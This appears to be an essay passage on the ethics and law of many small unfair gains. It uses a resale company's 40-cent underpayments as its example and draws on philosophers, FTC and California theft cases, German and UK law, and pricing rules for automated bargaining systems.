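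This gives the regulator a good reason to go after the company, but it doesn't make any seller's complaint larger. A better argument for more than mild blame would focus on the company itself, which gained $2 million by adopting a single pricing rule.

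## Is it worse when one taker makes all the deals?

If a company's pricing rule underpays a million sellers by $2 each a year, each seller has only a mild complaint, but the company unfairly gains $2 million a year. Even if nobody suffers a serious loss, the practice might be seriously exploitative because the total gain is large, because so many people are underpaid, or because one decision caused all the underpayments.

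### What theories of exploitation leave open

Philosophers have mostly asked which deals are exploitative, and less often how serious each case is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Alan Wertheimer distinguished the moral weight of exploitation, which is the intensity of the wrong, from its moral force, which is what the parties or society have reason to do about it.

Wertheimer tests a price by comparing it with what informed and unpressured people would agree on in a competitive market. If they would agree on $20, paying $19.60 is unfair. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a similar view and calls exploitation "transaction specific", so a shop can exploit a customer who is much richer than its owner. But a test that looks at one transaction at a time finds the same slight unfairness in the company's first purchase and its five-millionth,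 and doesn't measure how serious they are together.

It may not find even that much. The company gets its 40 cents by predicting how little each seller will accept, an advantage that Wertheimer's imaginary market leaves out. Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, objects that people who invest in gathering information are entitled to some return. The objection would be stronger if the company had learned something about the goods, because knowing how little a seller will take doesn't help anyone price her item correctly.

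The size of the gain matters in Valdman's definition in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, which condemns extracting excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse. Taking forty cents from one seller is hardly excessive, but taking $2 million from all of them might be. The definition could apply to each deal or to the total, and either way it doesn't specify how much worse a larger excess is.

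*Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause* (2014) discusses the other half of the definition and how vulnerable a person must be for it to apply. Scale can affect vulnerability too. A seller who dislikes one second-hand shop's offer can try another, but if a single company has bought every shop in town, she must accept its price or keep the item. That is no great hardship for a $20 item, but it could be for someone selling a car to pay the rent.

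Ferguson thinks price gougers are exploiters because they believe their gain wrongs the other person, or are to blame for not realising that it does. He doubts that they always take a larger share of the surplus than ordinary traders do, and he rejects the idea that exploitation is simply a greater degree of ordinary unfairness.

The two wrongs in this account are the unfair split and the gainer's failure to hold back when he had a moral reason to. Ferguson thinks failing through negligence is arguably less bad than failing knowingly, which is the closest he comes to ranking cases by seriousness. He doesn't discuss the number of deals or the exploiter's total gain. Still, his account raises the question of whether the resale company failed to hold back 5 million times or only once.

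### A large gain

Perhaps the practice is serious simply because $2 million is a lot of money to take unfairly. Stealing $2 million is a serious theft even if the owner can spare it. And since one company receives the whole sum, it seems we can judge its conduct without adding up what different sellers lost.

Suppose the company were replaced by a thousand independent shops, each of which buys 5,000 items a year and underpays by 40 cents an item. The sellers would lose as much as before, but each shop would gain only $2,000 a year. If seriousness depends on each taker's gain, one serious wrong would have become a thousand minor ones, even though the sellers would be no better off.

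This result is less strange than it looks. Whether one company takes $2 million or a thousand shopkeepers take $2,000 each, the sellers have the same reason to want the practice stopped, and a government has roughly the same reason to stop it. The difference is that the company has to answer for the whole total, while each shopkeeper answers only for $2,000. A thousand subsidiaries of one firm would still count as one taker.

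A company can also gain less than its sellers lose. Suppose the program cost $3 million to build, leaving the company worse off than if it had never underpaid anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a deal can be exploitative even if unforeseen costs leave the exploiter worse off than before. Or suppose competition forces the company to pass the $2 million on to the people who buy its second-hand goods. The company then keeps none of that money, but its sellers have still lost $2 million.

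To handle these cases, we would have to count what the company took from the sellers, whatever happened to the money afterwards. But that figure is just the sum of the sellers' losses, so looking at the total gain doesn't let us avoid adding up small losses. It does give us a reason to add these particular losses together, which is that one company caused them all.

### A long list of victims

The number of people might matter in itself. On this view, the company has wronged a million people, and even a slight wrong to someone counts for something beyond the money she lost. Ferguson gives this idea some support, because he thinks a gainer who ignores a reason to hold back disrespects the other person, which is a wrong on top of the unfair price.

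However, judging exploitation by the number of victims alone gives absurd results. The company could collect the same $2 million by taking one cent from each of 200 million people. That would create 200 times as many victims, but hardly anyone would call it 200 times as bad, and if anything it seems slightly better.

A more careful version gives each unfair purchase a small fixed weight in addition to the money. If the weight is equivalent to losing $1, the company's 5 million purchases count as $7 million, with $2 million for the money and $5 million for the disrespect. But the scheme that takes one cent from each of 200 million people then counts as $202 million, which makes it look nearly thirty times as bad. If the weight is only one cent, the company's purchases count as $2.05 million, so the number of purchases hardly matters.

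How much the number of victims matters could also depend on how insulting the unfairness is. It would then matter a great deal when merchants single out Jews for higher prices, and much less when a program underpays everyone alike.

Together, the thousand shops also treat exactly as many people unfairly as the one company does, so the number of victims can't explain why it might be worse for one taker to make all the deals.

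### One decision

Somebody at the resale company approved a rule under which the program offers 40 cents less than the fair price. That person knew roughly how many items the company buys in a year, and so could work out the total. The argument from one decision is that people are responsible for what they knowingly choose, and this person chose a transfer of about $2 million, which the 5 million purchases merely carried out. Similar reasoning appears in theft law, which can treat many takings under one plan as a single theft.

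A shopkeeper, by contrast, might sometimes round a price in his own favour when he is tired or a customer is rude. Over many years he might take $2,000 this way without ever deciding to take that much, and on any given day he might have behaved better. His lapses are separate, and if we blame him for the total, it is mainly because he should have noticed the habit.

Ferguson describes a firm that opens a shop abroad for strategic reasons, foreseeing that it will be able to pay its few employees an unfair wage. Saving on wages isn't the firm's aim, but Ferguson thinks it is still responsible for underpaying them. By the same reasoning, the resale company can't excuse itself by saying that it adopted the program only to save staff time, if it foresaw what the program would pay.

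Another example, from Berkey's *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation?*, supports judging the terms a taker sets before any deal takes place. In it, a man has one dose of a drug that ten people need to survive. He bought it for $10 and offers it to any one of them in return for 90% of her income for the rest of her life. All ten beg to be chosen. He picks one, and the other nine die.

Berkey argues that the man wronged all ten people, not only the woman who accepted his terms, because he owed it to each of them to give one of them the dose at a reasonable price. So part of the wrong lies in the terms he was willing to offer, which he settled before he chose anybody. The resale company also settles its terms before it meets a seller. But the parallel is limited, because the man had a duty to hand over the drug and the company has no duty to buy anyone's old coat.

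The thousand shops are a problem for this argument, because each shopkeeper may also have decided, once, to pay 40 cents too little on all 5,000 of his purchases. He and the company's manager both chose a rule, and the only difference is that his moves $2,000 and the manager's moves $2 million. That each made a single decision is a reason to judge the rule as a whole, but we still need the total to say how bad the rule is.

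The number of decisions is also easy to manipulate. A company could have its managers approve the rule afresh every morning, which would turn one decision worth $2 million into 365 decisions worth about $5,500 each. This shouldn't improve our view of the company. We should judge it by whether the people in charge could foresee and control the total, and daily approval would only give them more chances to stop.

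I think the size of a business is a poor guide to the character of the person who runs it, so a large trader who underpays by 2% may be no greedier than a small one who does the same. He simply has more customers. But it is much easier for him to do better. Suppose an independent check of a pricing rule costs $50,000. For the shopkeeper, that is 25 times the $2,000 at stake, and nobody could reasonably expect him to pay it. For the company, it is 2.5% of the $2 million at stake.

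On Ferguson's account, a shopkeeper who has misjudged the fair price by 40 cents may have a good excuse, but a company that never checked whether its prices were fair has a much worse one. Avoiding the question on purpose would not help the company, because, as Ferguson points out, people who keep themselves ignorant to escape blame are usually negligent, and so exploit others anyway.

The case is harder when there is no rule to approve. An AI agent may choose its tactics separately in each negotiation, and its owner may have told it only to get good prices. The owner has chosen to use the agent, but he has not decided to take 40 cents from anybody, so he is at most careless. If he later finds from his records that the agent consistently pays too little, and he keeps using it, he has chosen the underpayment just as if he had programmed it.

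A single decision can do great damage without being a great wrong. A good-faith error of one cent on each of 200 million purchases would cost the sellers $2 million, just as the resale company's rule does, but nobody would have exploited them, and the error might not even be careless.

### The sellers are still better off

The company's strongest defence is that, at $3.60 an item, its sellers are together $18 million better off than if it had bought nothing. A fair deal would have given them $2 million more, but the company was under no obligation to offer one.

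Berkey sets out how this becomes an argument that the deals are permissible. The company is allowed to refuse to buy. By the non-worseness claim, a deal that both sides freely accept and gain from cannot be morally worse than refusing. An option that is no worse than a permissible one must also be permissible, so the company is allowed to buy at $19.60.

If the argument works, the same three steps would also show that the company may pay $16.01, leaving each seller one cent better off per item. Sellers as a group would then gain $50,000 a year and the company almost $40 million. Scale doesn't weaken the defence either. If a critic adds up the sellers' losses across all purchases, the company can add up their gains, which in the original case are nine times as large at any number of purchases.

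One reply is that refusing to deal isn't always permissible. The man with the drug must provide it at a reasonable price, so he can't defend his terms by saying that he could have kept it. Berkey uses a simpler case, with one dose and one patient, to show that even people who accept the non-worseness claim should condemn him. This reply is weak against a company that is free to refuse to buy a $20 item.

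The snow shovel example in the earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a better reply. After a blizzard, a hardware shop raises the price of a shovel from $15 to $30, and a customer pays because the shovel is worth more than that to her. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that even if such a deal is wrong, the customer has no grievance, since she comes out ahead. But the shop could have sold at $30, sold at $15, or not sold at all, and the customer does worse at $30 than at $15.

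The encyclopedia contrasts this with a blood transfusion that suits only one of two patients. Giving it to him makes nobody worse off, because the other patient could not have benefited from it. In the shovel case, the shop could have chosen an outcome that was better for the customer.

This reply works particularly well against the resale company. The company would surely have kept buying at the fair price, because it would still have gained $20 million a year. Comparing its prices with no deal at all means comparing them with an outcome that was never likely.

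A defender of the company can insist that refusing was permissible, even if it was unlikely. Answering this defense requires rejecting a step in the argument. Most philosophers who think a beneficial deal can be wrong even when refusing it would be permissible reject the non-worseness claim itself. They think the wrong lies in some feature of the deal, usually its unfair terms, that is absent when there is no deal. On this view, people have no duty to trade, but if they do trade, they must do so fairly.

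*Exploitation's grounding problem* points to a difficulty with basing this conditional duty on people's interests. If a seller has a right to a fair price because it serves her interests, she should have an even stronger claim to some deal rather than none, since having no deal serves her worst. One possible reply is that the duty also protects her from unfair treatment, and a company that never deals with her can't treat her unfairly. That fits Ferguson's view that exploiters show disrespect, but it makes the size of her loss less central, so it doesn't help show that the practice is serious because of the money.

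Others keep the non-worseness claim but deny that an option must be permissible if it is no worse than a permissible one. Charity raises a similar puzzle. We may be allowed to give nothing, and giving to a wasteful charity does more good than giving nothing, but it still seems wrong to pick the wasteful charity when a better one would cost no more. Joe Horton argues that the charity and exploitation puzzles need different answers, while Muñoz proposes a single answer to both in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*.

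The donor can do better at no cost to himself, but the company must give up 40 cents to pay a fair price. Paying fairly would take $2 million of the $22 million it gains from the purchases, which is a real sacrifice, though not enough to make it stop buying. If the company may do nothing for its sellers, we need a further reason why it must accept a smaller profit once it starts to help them. The fairness of the split seems to me to be that reason, but it won't persuade people who don't already believe in a duty to split fairly.

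The company could also argue that the sellers consented. *Exploitation’s grounding problem* argues that we accept people can validly buy cigarettes and lottery tickets, which tend to make them worse off, so it would be odd if they couldn't validly accept an unfair price that makes them better off. But the lottery comparison doesn't fit the company's case well, because people who buy tickets generally know that the odds are against them, while the sellers don't know that the program offers everyone less than the fair price.

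The $18 million is much more relevant to what outsiders should do. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* argues for considering the obligations of the parties to a deal separately from those of third parties. A government that closed the company down would cost its sellers $18 million to save them from losing $2 million. That is a reason to leave the company open, and perhaps to make it change its prices, but it doesn't give the company a reason to keep the $2 million.

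The company also cannot take credit for the whole $18 million, because the sellers supplied the goods and the surplus came from both sides trading. But the company differs from a thief, because its sellers end the year richer than they would have been without it.

### Many minor wrongs and one ruined victim

Suppose the company's owner could make his $2 million either by underpaying a million sellers by $2 each or by defrauding 101 people of $19,800 each, leaving each of them with $200 of their $20,000 savings. His gain is the same and he makes one decision either way. Almost everyone would much rather he underpaid the sellers. If the size of his gain determined how serious the wrong was, the two wrongs would be equally serious, and we would have no reason on that ground to prefer either.

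The two cases differ partly in harm, but also in what the taker is willing to do to somebody. To defraud the 101, he must accept ruining each of them for his own profit. The man who underpays his sellers has never had to override anyone's objection to losing more than $2. He may be horrified at the thought of taking anybody's savings, and may underpay people precisely because he thinks they won't mind.

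The number of sellers still seems to matter. Suppose he underpaid a million people last year and extends the practice to a billion people this year, taking $2 billion. If only the largest loss to any one person mattered, his conduct would be no worse this year, which is hard to believe when he has added 999 million victims.

If both judgements are right, seriousness grows with the number of minor wrongs, but there may still be no number of them that is as serious as ruining one person. Full aggregation implies that there is. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, about 46,000 sellers who each lose $2 would equal one ruined victim, and the company's million sellers would equal about 22 ruined victims. People who accept this should regard the company's owner as worse than a swindler who has ruined a dozen families.

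That is very hard to accept as a judgement of blame, even for someone who accepts it as a measure of harm. Another view is that each further minor wrong adds a little less than the one before, and the total never reaches the seriousness of ruining somebody. The company's conduct could then be much worse than shortchanging one customer and still be much less serious than the swindler's.

With a ceiling on blame, once the company has underpaid enough people, underpaying one more adds little to the total, so its reason to treat the next seller fairly almost disappears. But she has the same claim to a fair price as the first seller did. A defender of the ceiling would have to say that it limits how much blame the company deserves overall, not how much it owes each seller. I find that more plausible than either extreme, though it means the company's blame and the money it ought to repay can grow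 at different rates.

A rule can take 40 cents on average without taking it from everyone. A program that predicts the lowest price each person will accept could pay the full $20 to nine sellers in ten and only $16 to the tenth, who needs the cash today. The company would still collect $2 million under a single rule, but with a tenth as many victims. Each of those 100,000 sellers would lose $20 a year and receive only the least she would accept, so the practice would come much closer to meeting Valdman's test.

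## How does the law treat many small takings?

A court would give a seller who found out about the 40 cents little help if it looked only at her loss of $2 a year, but it might take the case seriously if it looked at the company's $2 million. Legislators and judges have chosen different totals for different purposes, and they do not always require proof that the taker intended harm.

| Rule | What the court or agency adds up | Fault required |
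|---|---|---|
| US ban on unfair business practices | The losses of all affected consumers | None |
| California theft law | Everything taken under one plan, at least from the same owner | Intent to steal |
| German profit-stripping rule | The firm's profit from all its customers | Intent or gross negligence |
| Class action | The losses of everyone in the class | Depends on the claim |

Paying a willing seller $19.60 for a $20 item probably breaks none of these rules, because people may generally bargain for a good price. But the rules show how courts reason about small sums once something else, such as a lie or a broken promise, has made the taking unlawful.

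### A small harm to a large number of people

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, can ban business practices that are unfair even if they deceive nobody. In a letter to two senators, the FTC (1980) set out a three-part test for unfairness. The practice must cause consumers substantial injury, its benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury, and consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it. Congress wrote the test into law in 1994.

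The FTC can add up small losses across people, because under the letter's twelfth footnote an injury may be substantial if "it does a small harm to a large number of people". The letter also excludes "trivial or merely speculative harms", which on its own seems to rule out a loss of 40 cents, but it sets no minimum loss per person.

Between 1966 and 1975, the pest control company Orkin sold termite protection with a "lifetime" guarantee, which customers could renew each year for a fee stated in the contract. In 1980 it told about 207,000 of these customers that their fees would rise by 40% or to $25, whichever was more. According to the Eleventh Circuit's appeal ruling, *Orkin Exterminating Company Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (1988), nothing in the contracts allowed the increase.

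Orkin's president had worked out the total beforehand. In a memo on the advantages and drawbacks, he listed one advantage, $2,286,614 in potential extra income, which he calculated as 40% of the fees on 232,969 accounts, less 5% for cancellations. One drawback he listed was that longstanding employees might feel the company was going back on its word.

By the end of 1984 the increase had brought in about $7.5 million. In a speech on the FTC's powers, Beales, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, estimated that it cost each customer about $7 a year. Those who kept paying may have lost closer to $13 a year, since only about 143,000 were still paying the higher fee in 1984. Either way, each customer lost little, and the company's extra income was nearly $2 million a year, close to the resale company's.

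The Eleventh Circuit upheld the FTC's finding that the injury was substantial. Orkin said it had relied on its lawyers' advice. The judges assumed this was true but held that it didn't matter, because the purpose of the law, in the words of an earlier case, is "to protect the public, not punish the wrongdoer".

They also agreed that customers couldn't reasonably have avoided the loss. Nothing in the contracts warned of an increase, and there was no evidence that other firms would offer equally good terms. Orkin restored the old fee for about 21,500 people, but it didn't tell customers about this option unless they complained.

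The FTC's *In the Matter of Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc* (1986) ordered the company to restore the old fees and notify the customers, but not to repay the $7 million. The Justice Department's *Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1988) explains that to make Orkin repay it, the FTC would have had to bring a separate case and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. So the size of the total was enough to stop the practice, but the FTC needed proof of something like blame to recover the money. Aquinas's rule on defective goods, by contrast, required compensation even from a blameless trader.

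### How large must the total be?

In 2014 the FTC's commissioners disagreed about how to judge the total harm from many small charges. Apple had not told parents that typing in a password let children buy things inside apps for the next 15 minutes. Tens of thousands of people complained, and Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million. Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented. He calculated that even if the real harm were ten times as large, it would be only a few hundredths of a percent of Apple's sales, which he considered insubstantial.

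Ohlhausen (2015), in *Weigh the Label, Not the Tractor*, defends the settlement, which she had voted for as a commissioner. She argues that the harm has to pass a threshold that doesn't depend on the firm's sales. Otherwise, she says, the FTC would go after small companies and leave large ones alone for doing the same damage. Hurka's objection to measuring wrongs as percentages supports her, though he was writing about duties to do good.

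She also argues that the FTC should weigh the harm only against the benefits of the particular practice. Her title refers to a 1984 case about tractors that could spray burning fuel when the driver opened a hot tank. The manufacturer had sold about 1.3 million tractors, and twelve people were known to have been hurt. The FTC weighed these injuries against the cost of warning drivers, at most $2.8 million, and did not count the overall benefits of tractors to farmers.

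The resale company's strongest defence is that its sellers end the year $18 million better off. Under Ohlhausen's approach, the FTC would count only the benefits that came from paying sellers 40 cents too little. The $18 million wouldn't count, because the sellers would have gained at least as much from fair prices. If the company had passed on its savings to the people who buy its second-hand goods, however, the lower prices would count as a benefit.

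The company would still have a good chance of winning on the third part of the test. Each seller sees the offer and can decline it, and nobody promised her $20. Orkin's contracts had fixed the price, so the FTC didn't need a theory of fair prices. Beales says that high prices are not unfair, partly because they attract new competitors, and similar reasoning applies to a buyer who offers low prices.

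The FTC could reply that the sellers lacked information. Its letter mentions firms that withhold critical price or performance data, such as the octane rating of petrol. But the octane rating is a fact about the product, while a company that is buying something doesn't normally reveal the most it would pay.

### When petty thefts become a grand theft

Theft law usually separates minor from serious cases at a fixed sum, so several minor takings can become a serious case if a court adds them together. In California that sum is now $950, up from $200 in the 1950s.

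In *People v. Bailey* (1961), the California Supreme Court treated a series of small welfare payments as one grand theft because "one intention, one general impulse, and one plan" lay behind them all. Helen Bailey, who was receiving welfare for herself and her two children, told the county that the man living in her home was a lodger, and later that he had moved out, when they were living as husband and wife. Over about a year and a half, she took $3,064 that she was not entitled to, in payments of less than $200 each.

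Half a century later, the manager of a motorcycle dealership arranged 20 sales to fictitious buyers. The vehicles were worth between $9,100 and more than $20,000 each, and the dealership lost over $250,000. This time the defendant wanted the court to combine the thefts, because he would then have one conviction instead of 20.

The California Supreme Court's *People v. Whitmer* (2014) rejected a manager's argument that, under *People v. Bailey*, thefts committed under a single scheme could bring only one conviction. It agreed with a lower court that a serial thief should not get a "felony discount". Bailey had told one lie and then received the payments, whereas the manager had prepared new paperwork for each fraud. Separate and distinct acts of theft can therefore lead to separate convictions, even under a single scheme. The manager was still left with only one conviction, because earlier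 rulings had favoured him and the court would not apply the new rule to his past conduct.

If theft law applied to underpayment, the resale company would be more like Bailey, since it made one choice and received the money as a result. An AI agent that invented a different false story in each negotiation would be more like the motorcycle manager. Its owner might then face many separate charges, although he had made fewer decisions himself.

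Bailey took money from only one victim, the county. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CALCRIM No. 1802. Theft* (2023), tells jurors to combine thefts only if the property came from the same owner. According to its notes, courts disagreed about cases with several victims.

In *People v. Columbia Research Corp* (1980), a company mailed identical brochures offering a holiday package for $15.95, and many people sent cheques. Nobody lost more than $200, the threshold for grand theft, but a California court allowed prosecutors to charge the payments together as one grand theft. Thirteen customers' payments were enough to pass the threshold. In a 1990 case about fraudulent bonds, by contrast, another California court treated thefts from different victims at different times as separate crimes.

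In 2022 California's legislators considered a bill to add the *Bailey* rule to the penal code. According to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2356* (2022), its sponsor was concerned about organised shoplifters who each steal less than $950 from a shop that loses thousands in total. The rule has been part of the code since 2023, according to Owen, a lawyer for the state's penal code committee. The shop bears the whole loss, like the villagers in Glover's story, so the sponsor's concern is mainly about how small thefts accumulate.

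A person who steals $15.95 from each of 13 people takes about as much as someone who steals $207 from one. Courts that combine the 13 thefts treat the two thieves alike, as full aggregation does. Someone who looks at the largest individual loss would consider the first thief's crimes less serious. The judges who disagreed about these cases were partly disagreeing, like the philosophers, about whether to add up small losses.

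### Taking away the profit

Section 10 of Germany's Act against Unfair Competition, in force since 2004, lets consumer groups and certain other bodies sue a firm that has profited from unfair practices at the expense of many customers. If they win, the firm must hand over its profit.

The money goes to the federal treasury, not to the customers. The rule was meant for what German lawyers call scattered losses, which are so small that hardly any victim would bother to sue. It keeps the firm from profiting, and nobody has to find the victims and pay each of them a few cents.

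Until October 2023 the firm had to have acted intentionally, but gross negligence is now enough. This matters for automated systems because a company may have ignored obvious signs that its software misled people without ever deciding to mislead anyone. Ferguson's test of what a gainer ought to have known is stricter because it also covers ordinary carelessness.

Associations have rarely used section 10, and few have won. They have to pay legal costs if they lose, and any proceeds go to the state. For most of the rule's history, they also had to prove the intent of the firm's managers, and it is difficult to calculate the profit from one practice.

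The rule also fits the resale company poorly. It protects a firm's customers, so it probably doesn't cover people who sell to the firm. And if competition had forced the company to pass the $2 million on to its buyers, there would be little profit left to take.

### Why nobody sues over $30

People who lose small sums can in principle sue for themselves, but the FTC notes in its letter that a private lawsuit may be "too expensive to be practicable". The American judge Richard Posner wrote in a 2004 ruling that "only a lunatic or a fanatic" sues over such a small sum.

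Class actions are meant to make small losses worth suing over. One person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the lawyers take their fee from what the whole group recovers. Suppose proving that a pricing practice was unlawful costs $600,000. Nobody would spend that to recover $2, but it could be worth spending to recover $2 million. The firm loses the money even though some of it may never reach the victims. Posting a cheque for $2 costs a good part of $2, and many people won't fill in a form to get one.

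Many companies put a clause in their contracts that sends disputes to private arbitration and forbids class actions. The California Supreme Court considered such a clause in *Discover Bank v. Superior Court* (2005). A credit card customer complained that the bank had charged a $29 late fee when a payment arrived on the due date but after 1 p.m.

The court held that companies could not enforce these clauses in standard consumer contracts when disputes were likely to involve small sums and the customer alleged a scheme to "deliberately cheat large numbers of consumers out of individually small sums of money". The judges reasoned that in such cases the clause would in effect excuse the company from responsibility for its own fraud.

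The US Supreme Court overturned this rule in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), by five votes to four. AT&T had charged Vincent and Liza Concepcion $30.22 in sales tax on a phone it advertised as free. The majority held that a 1925 federal law requiring courts to enforce arbitration agreements overrides the California rule. In its view, forcing companies to accept class proceedings would make arbitration slower, costlier and more formal.

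The two sides also disagreed about whether the Concepcions needed a class action. AT&T's contract promised at least $7,500 to any customer who won more in arbitration than the company had last offered, and the majority thought this left them better off than they would have been in a class. Justice Breyer, writing for the dissenters, doubted that any sensible lawyer would take on a claim for $30.22. He had the stronger point about deterrence, because a company can keep most of the money if few customers complain, even if all those who do complain do well.

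The majority ruled on which law governs arbitration, not on whether a scheme to take $30 from each of many people is a minor matter. A regulator can still act, because it never signed the contract.

### Apple's commission

The largest recent judgment on small overcharges came in October 2025, when the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, ruled that Apple had abused its dominant position and charged excessive and unfair prices. Rachael Kent, an academic, had sued on behalf of everyone in the UK who had bought apps, or made purchases inside them, on an iPhone or iPad. The case covered these buyers automatically unless they opted out.

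Apple usually took 30% of the price of an app. The tribunal thought that 17.5% would have been a fair commission for distributing apps, and that developers had passed on half of the difference to their customers. On those figures, the commission on a £10 app was £1.25 too high, and the customer paid about 62 pence of that.

Over roughly nine years this came to as much as £1.5 billion. Estimates of the number of users ranged from about 20 million to 36 million, so the average loss was about £40 to £75, much of it in sums below a pound. These are the findings of the first court to hear the case, and Apple said it disagreed and would appeal.

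The tribunal could award damages for the group as a whole without working out what each person had lost. This made it possible to try the case, but it also means the £1.5 billion is an estimate that depends heavily on the 17.5%. The judges had to decide what a fair price was, which the FTC didn't need to do with Orkin. They were willing to because Apple, unlike a second-hand dealer with ordinary competitors, controlled the only practical way to get apps onto its devices.

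### Claims that fail one by one

Class actions combine claims that are valid but too small to be worth pursuing individually. Courts sometimes face the harder question of whether claims that would fail separately can succeed together, which Ariel Porat and Eric Posner discuss in *Aggregation and Law* (2012).

In Porat and Posner's opening example, a plaintiff has two unrelated claims, each with a 40% chance of being valid. A court will usually reject both, because neither is more likely than not to be valid. But the chance that at least one is valid is 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). Porat and Posner call combining probabilities in this way factual aggregation. In normative aggregation, the facts are clear, and the court combines several considerations that would each be too weak to justify a remedy. They think courts mostly avoid both kinds but make exceptions, and that there is a case for aggregating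 more often.

Existing law sometimes considers small wrongs against one person together. An employee may win a harassment case over a long series of insults, none of which would have been serious enough alone. A judge may refuse to enforce a contract because of several harsh terms taken together.

Factual aggregation could help the resale company's sellers. Suppose the evidence about any one sale gives only a 40% chance that the price was unfair. A court that heard the sellers separately would dismiss all million cases, even though about 400,000 of them would probably be valid. A court that looked at the company's whole record could find a steady shortfall that no single sale reveals.

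Normative aggregation would not help the sellers as easily. The insulted employee suffers every insult herself, so the court is judging how badly one person has been treated. The sellers' grievances, however, belong to a million people. A class action doesn't merge these grievances, since each member still claims only what she lost.

### New rules on automated prices

Recent rules on automated pricing mostly deal with disclosure and collusion. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has set a price using their personal data. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation, which may be thousands of times what the customer lost. The European Union has required a similar notice for online sales since 2022.

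These notices disclose that an algorithm set the price but leave out the most important information, which is whether the customer is paying more than other people and by how much. The New York law also probably doesn't cover companies that buy from consumers, because it concerns prices that consumers pay.

Since January 2026, California's competition law has had rules on pricing software that several firms share. Firms may not use such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and nobody may force a firm to adopt the price it recommends. This could help a person who loses $1.60 to each of 500 companies if the companies had agreed to rely on one vendor's program, but not if 500 programs had each learned independently to underpay her. None of these rules limits how far a price may be from a fair one, or sets a threshold at which many small differences become serious.

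### Deterrence, cost and blame

The rules in these cases often exist for reasons that have little to do with how serious a wrong is, so the cases don't show that the law regards many small takings as a serious wrong.

A firm that repays only the people who complain will usually profit from taking small sums. Orkin, for example, restored the old fee for about a tenth of the customers it had written to. Making such a firm pay for the total loss removes the incentive, which is a good reason to add up the losses even if each is trivial.

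The FTC once listed "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous" conduct among its criteria for unfairness. In its 1980 letter, it said it had never relied on this criterion alone and would not in future, because truly unethical conduct nearly always injures consumers or violates public policy anyway. So its finding against Orkin shows that the practice did substantial harm, but not how much blame the company deserved.

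The legal line between minor and serious theft is drawn partly to limit public spending. A 2014 California ballot measure made most thefts of up to $950 misdemeanours, partly to save money on prisons. The cost of prisons does not make a person who steals $900 any less to blame.

The lack of a legal remedy is equally weak evidence that a practice is harmless. The Concepcions' case was decided under a law about arbitration, and a court may refuse to judge a price because working out a fair one would cost too much. But rules on harassment and fraud do seem to reflect a judgment about how badly someone has behaved.

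Theft law is probably the best place to look for such judgments, because its purpose is partly to punish people in proportion to their guilt. Its "one plan" idea resembles the argument that a person who knowingly chooses a total is responsible for all of it. But the clearest case, Bailey, involved a single victim. California's courts disagreed about whether to add up small sums taken from many people, although the FTC readily added up such losses when it only wanted to stop a practice.

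## What should a system that bargains with millions do?

The law probably allows the resale company to pay $19.60 for a $20 item, so the company has to decide how its program should set prices. It could adopt one of five rules, each based on a different view of when small unfair gains matter. The table applies them to the company's 5 million yearly purchases, with limits chosen for illustration. The last column covers the person who makes 2,000 deals a year, assuming she makes them all with this company.

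| Rule | Yearly cost to the company | Returned to each seller | Yearly loss of someone with 2,000 deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within 50 cents of the fair price in every deal | $0 | $0 | $800 |
| Aim at the fair price, so that errors fall on both sides | $2 million | $2 | About $0 |
| Take at most $1 a year from any one person | $1 million | $1 | $1 |
| Keep at most $500,000 in total and refund the rest | $1.5 million | $1.50 | $200 |
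| Tell sellers about the 40 cents and let them choose | Depends on how many leave | $0 if they stay | $800 if she stays |

### Comparing the five rules

A limit on each deal suits someone who thinks, like the *Sefer ha-Chinuch*, that people forgive small overcharges. It is easy to apply because the program only has to check one deal at a time. But here it changes nothing, and it would even let the company pay 10 cents less on each deal than it does now and collect another $500,000. A program that always stayed just inside the generous one-sixth limit of Jewish law would take almost $16.7 million a year.

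A program that aims at the fair price still makes mistakes, but they mostly cancel out. If it missed by 40 cents in a random direction each time, the person with 2,000 deals would typically end the year about $18 ahead or behind. Nachmanides would approve of aiming at the fair price because it rules out deliberate overcharging of any size. People who care only about the company's total gain can support it too, because the total overcharge falls to about zero.

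However, errors that average zero can still hurt one group of sellers. Suppose the program overpaid nine sellers in ten by 40 cents and underpaid the tenth, who needs cash today, by $3.60. Its errors would balance, but 100,000 people would each lose $18 a year. The company would have to check that errors cancel out among sellers in a hurry as well as among sellers in general.

A yearly cap per person fits the method of comparing people one at a time, because it limits the strongest complaint any seller could have. The cap doesn't limit the number of sellers, so a company that dealt with a billion people could take $1 billion a year under a $1 cap. It also does little for someone who loses money to many companies. If 500 companies each observed the cap, she could still lose $500 a year.

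A cap on the company's total gain makes sense if the company should be judged by that total, or by the one decision that produced it. If the company splits the refund in proportion to losses, the heavy trader gets back only three quarters of her $800. She would get more if it repaid the largest losses first. The refund would at least go to the sellers, whereas German profit stripping sends the money to the treasury.

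A company that can calculate the refund must already know the fair price, so it could have paid that price in the first place. Refunds make more sense when a company discovers a bias in its favor that nobody planned, for instance in the records of an AI agent that chooses its own tactics.

The program could disclose the gap and rely on each seller's consent. It would make the open statement that Shneur Zalman's code asks for, telling her that the company values her item at $20 and is offering $19.60. The company makes $4.40 on each purchase at $19.60 and would make $4 at the fair price of $20. So if more than about 9% of sellers refused the lower offer, the company would have earned more by paying $20.

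Sellers who refuse the deal also lose $3.60 unless they find another buyer. Those who accept may not have read the notice, or may need the money too badly to refuse. Disclosure is therefore fairest when sellers have other buyers, which is also when it is most likely to make the company raise its price.

### Estimating a stranger's lowest price

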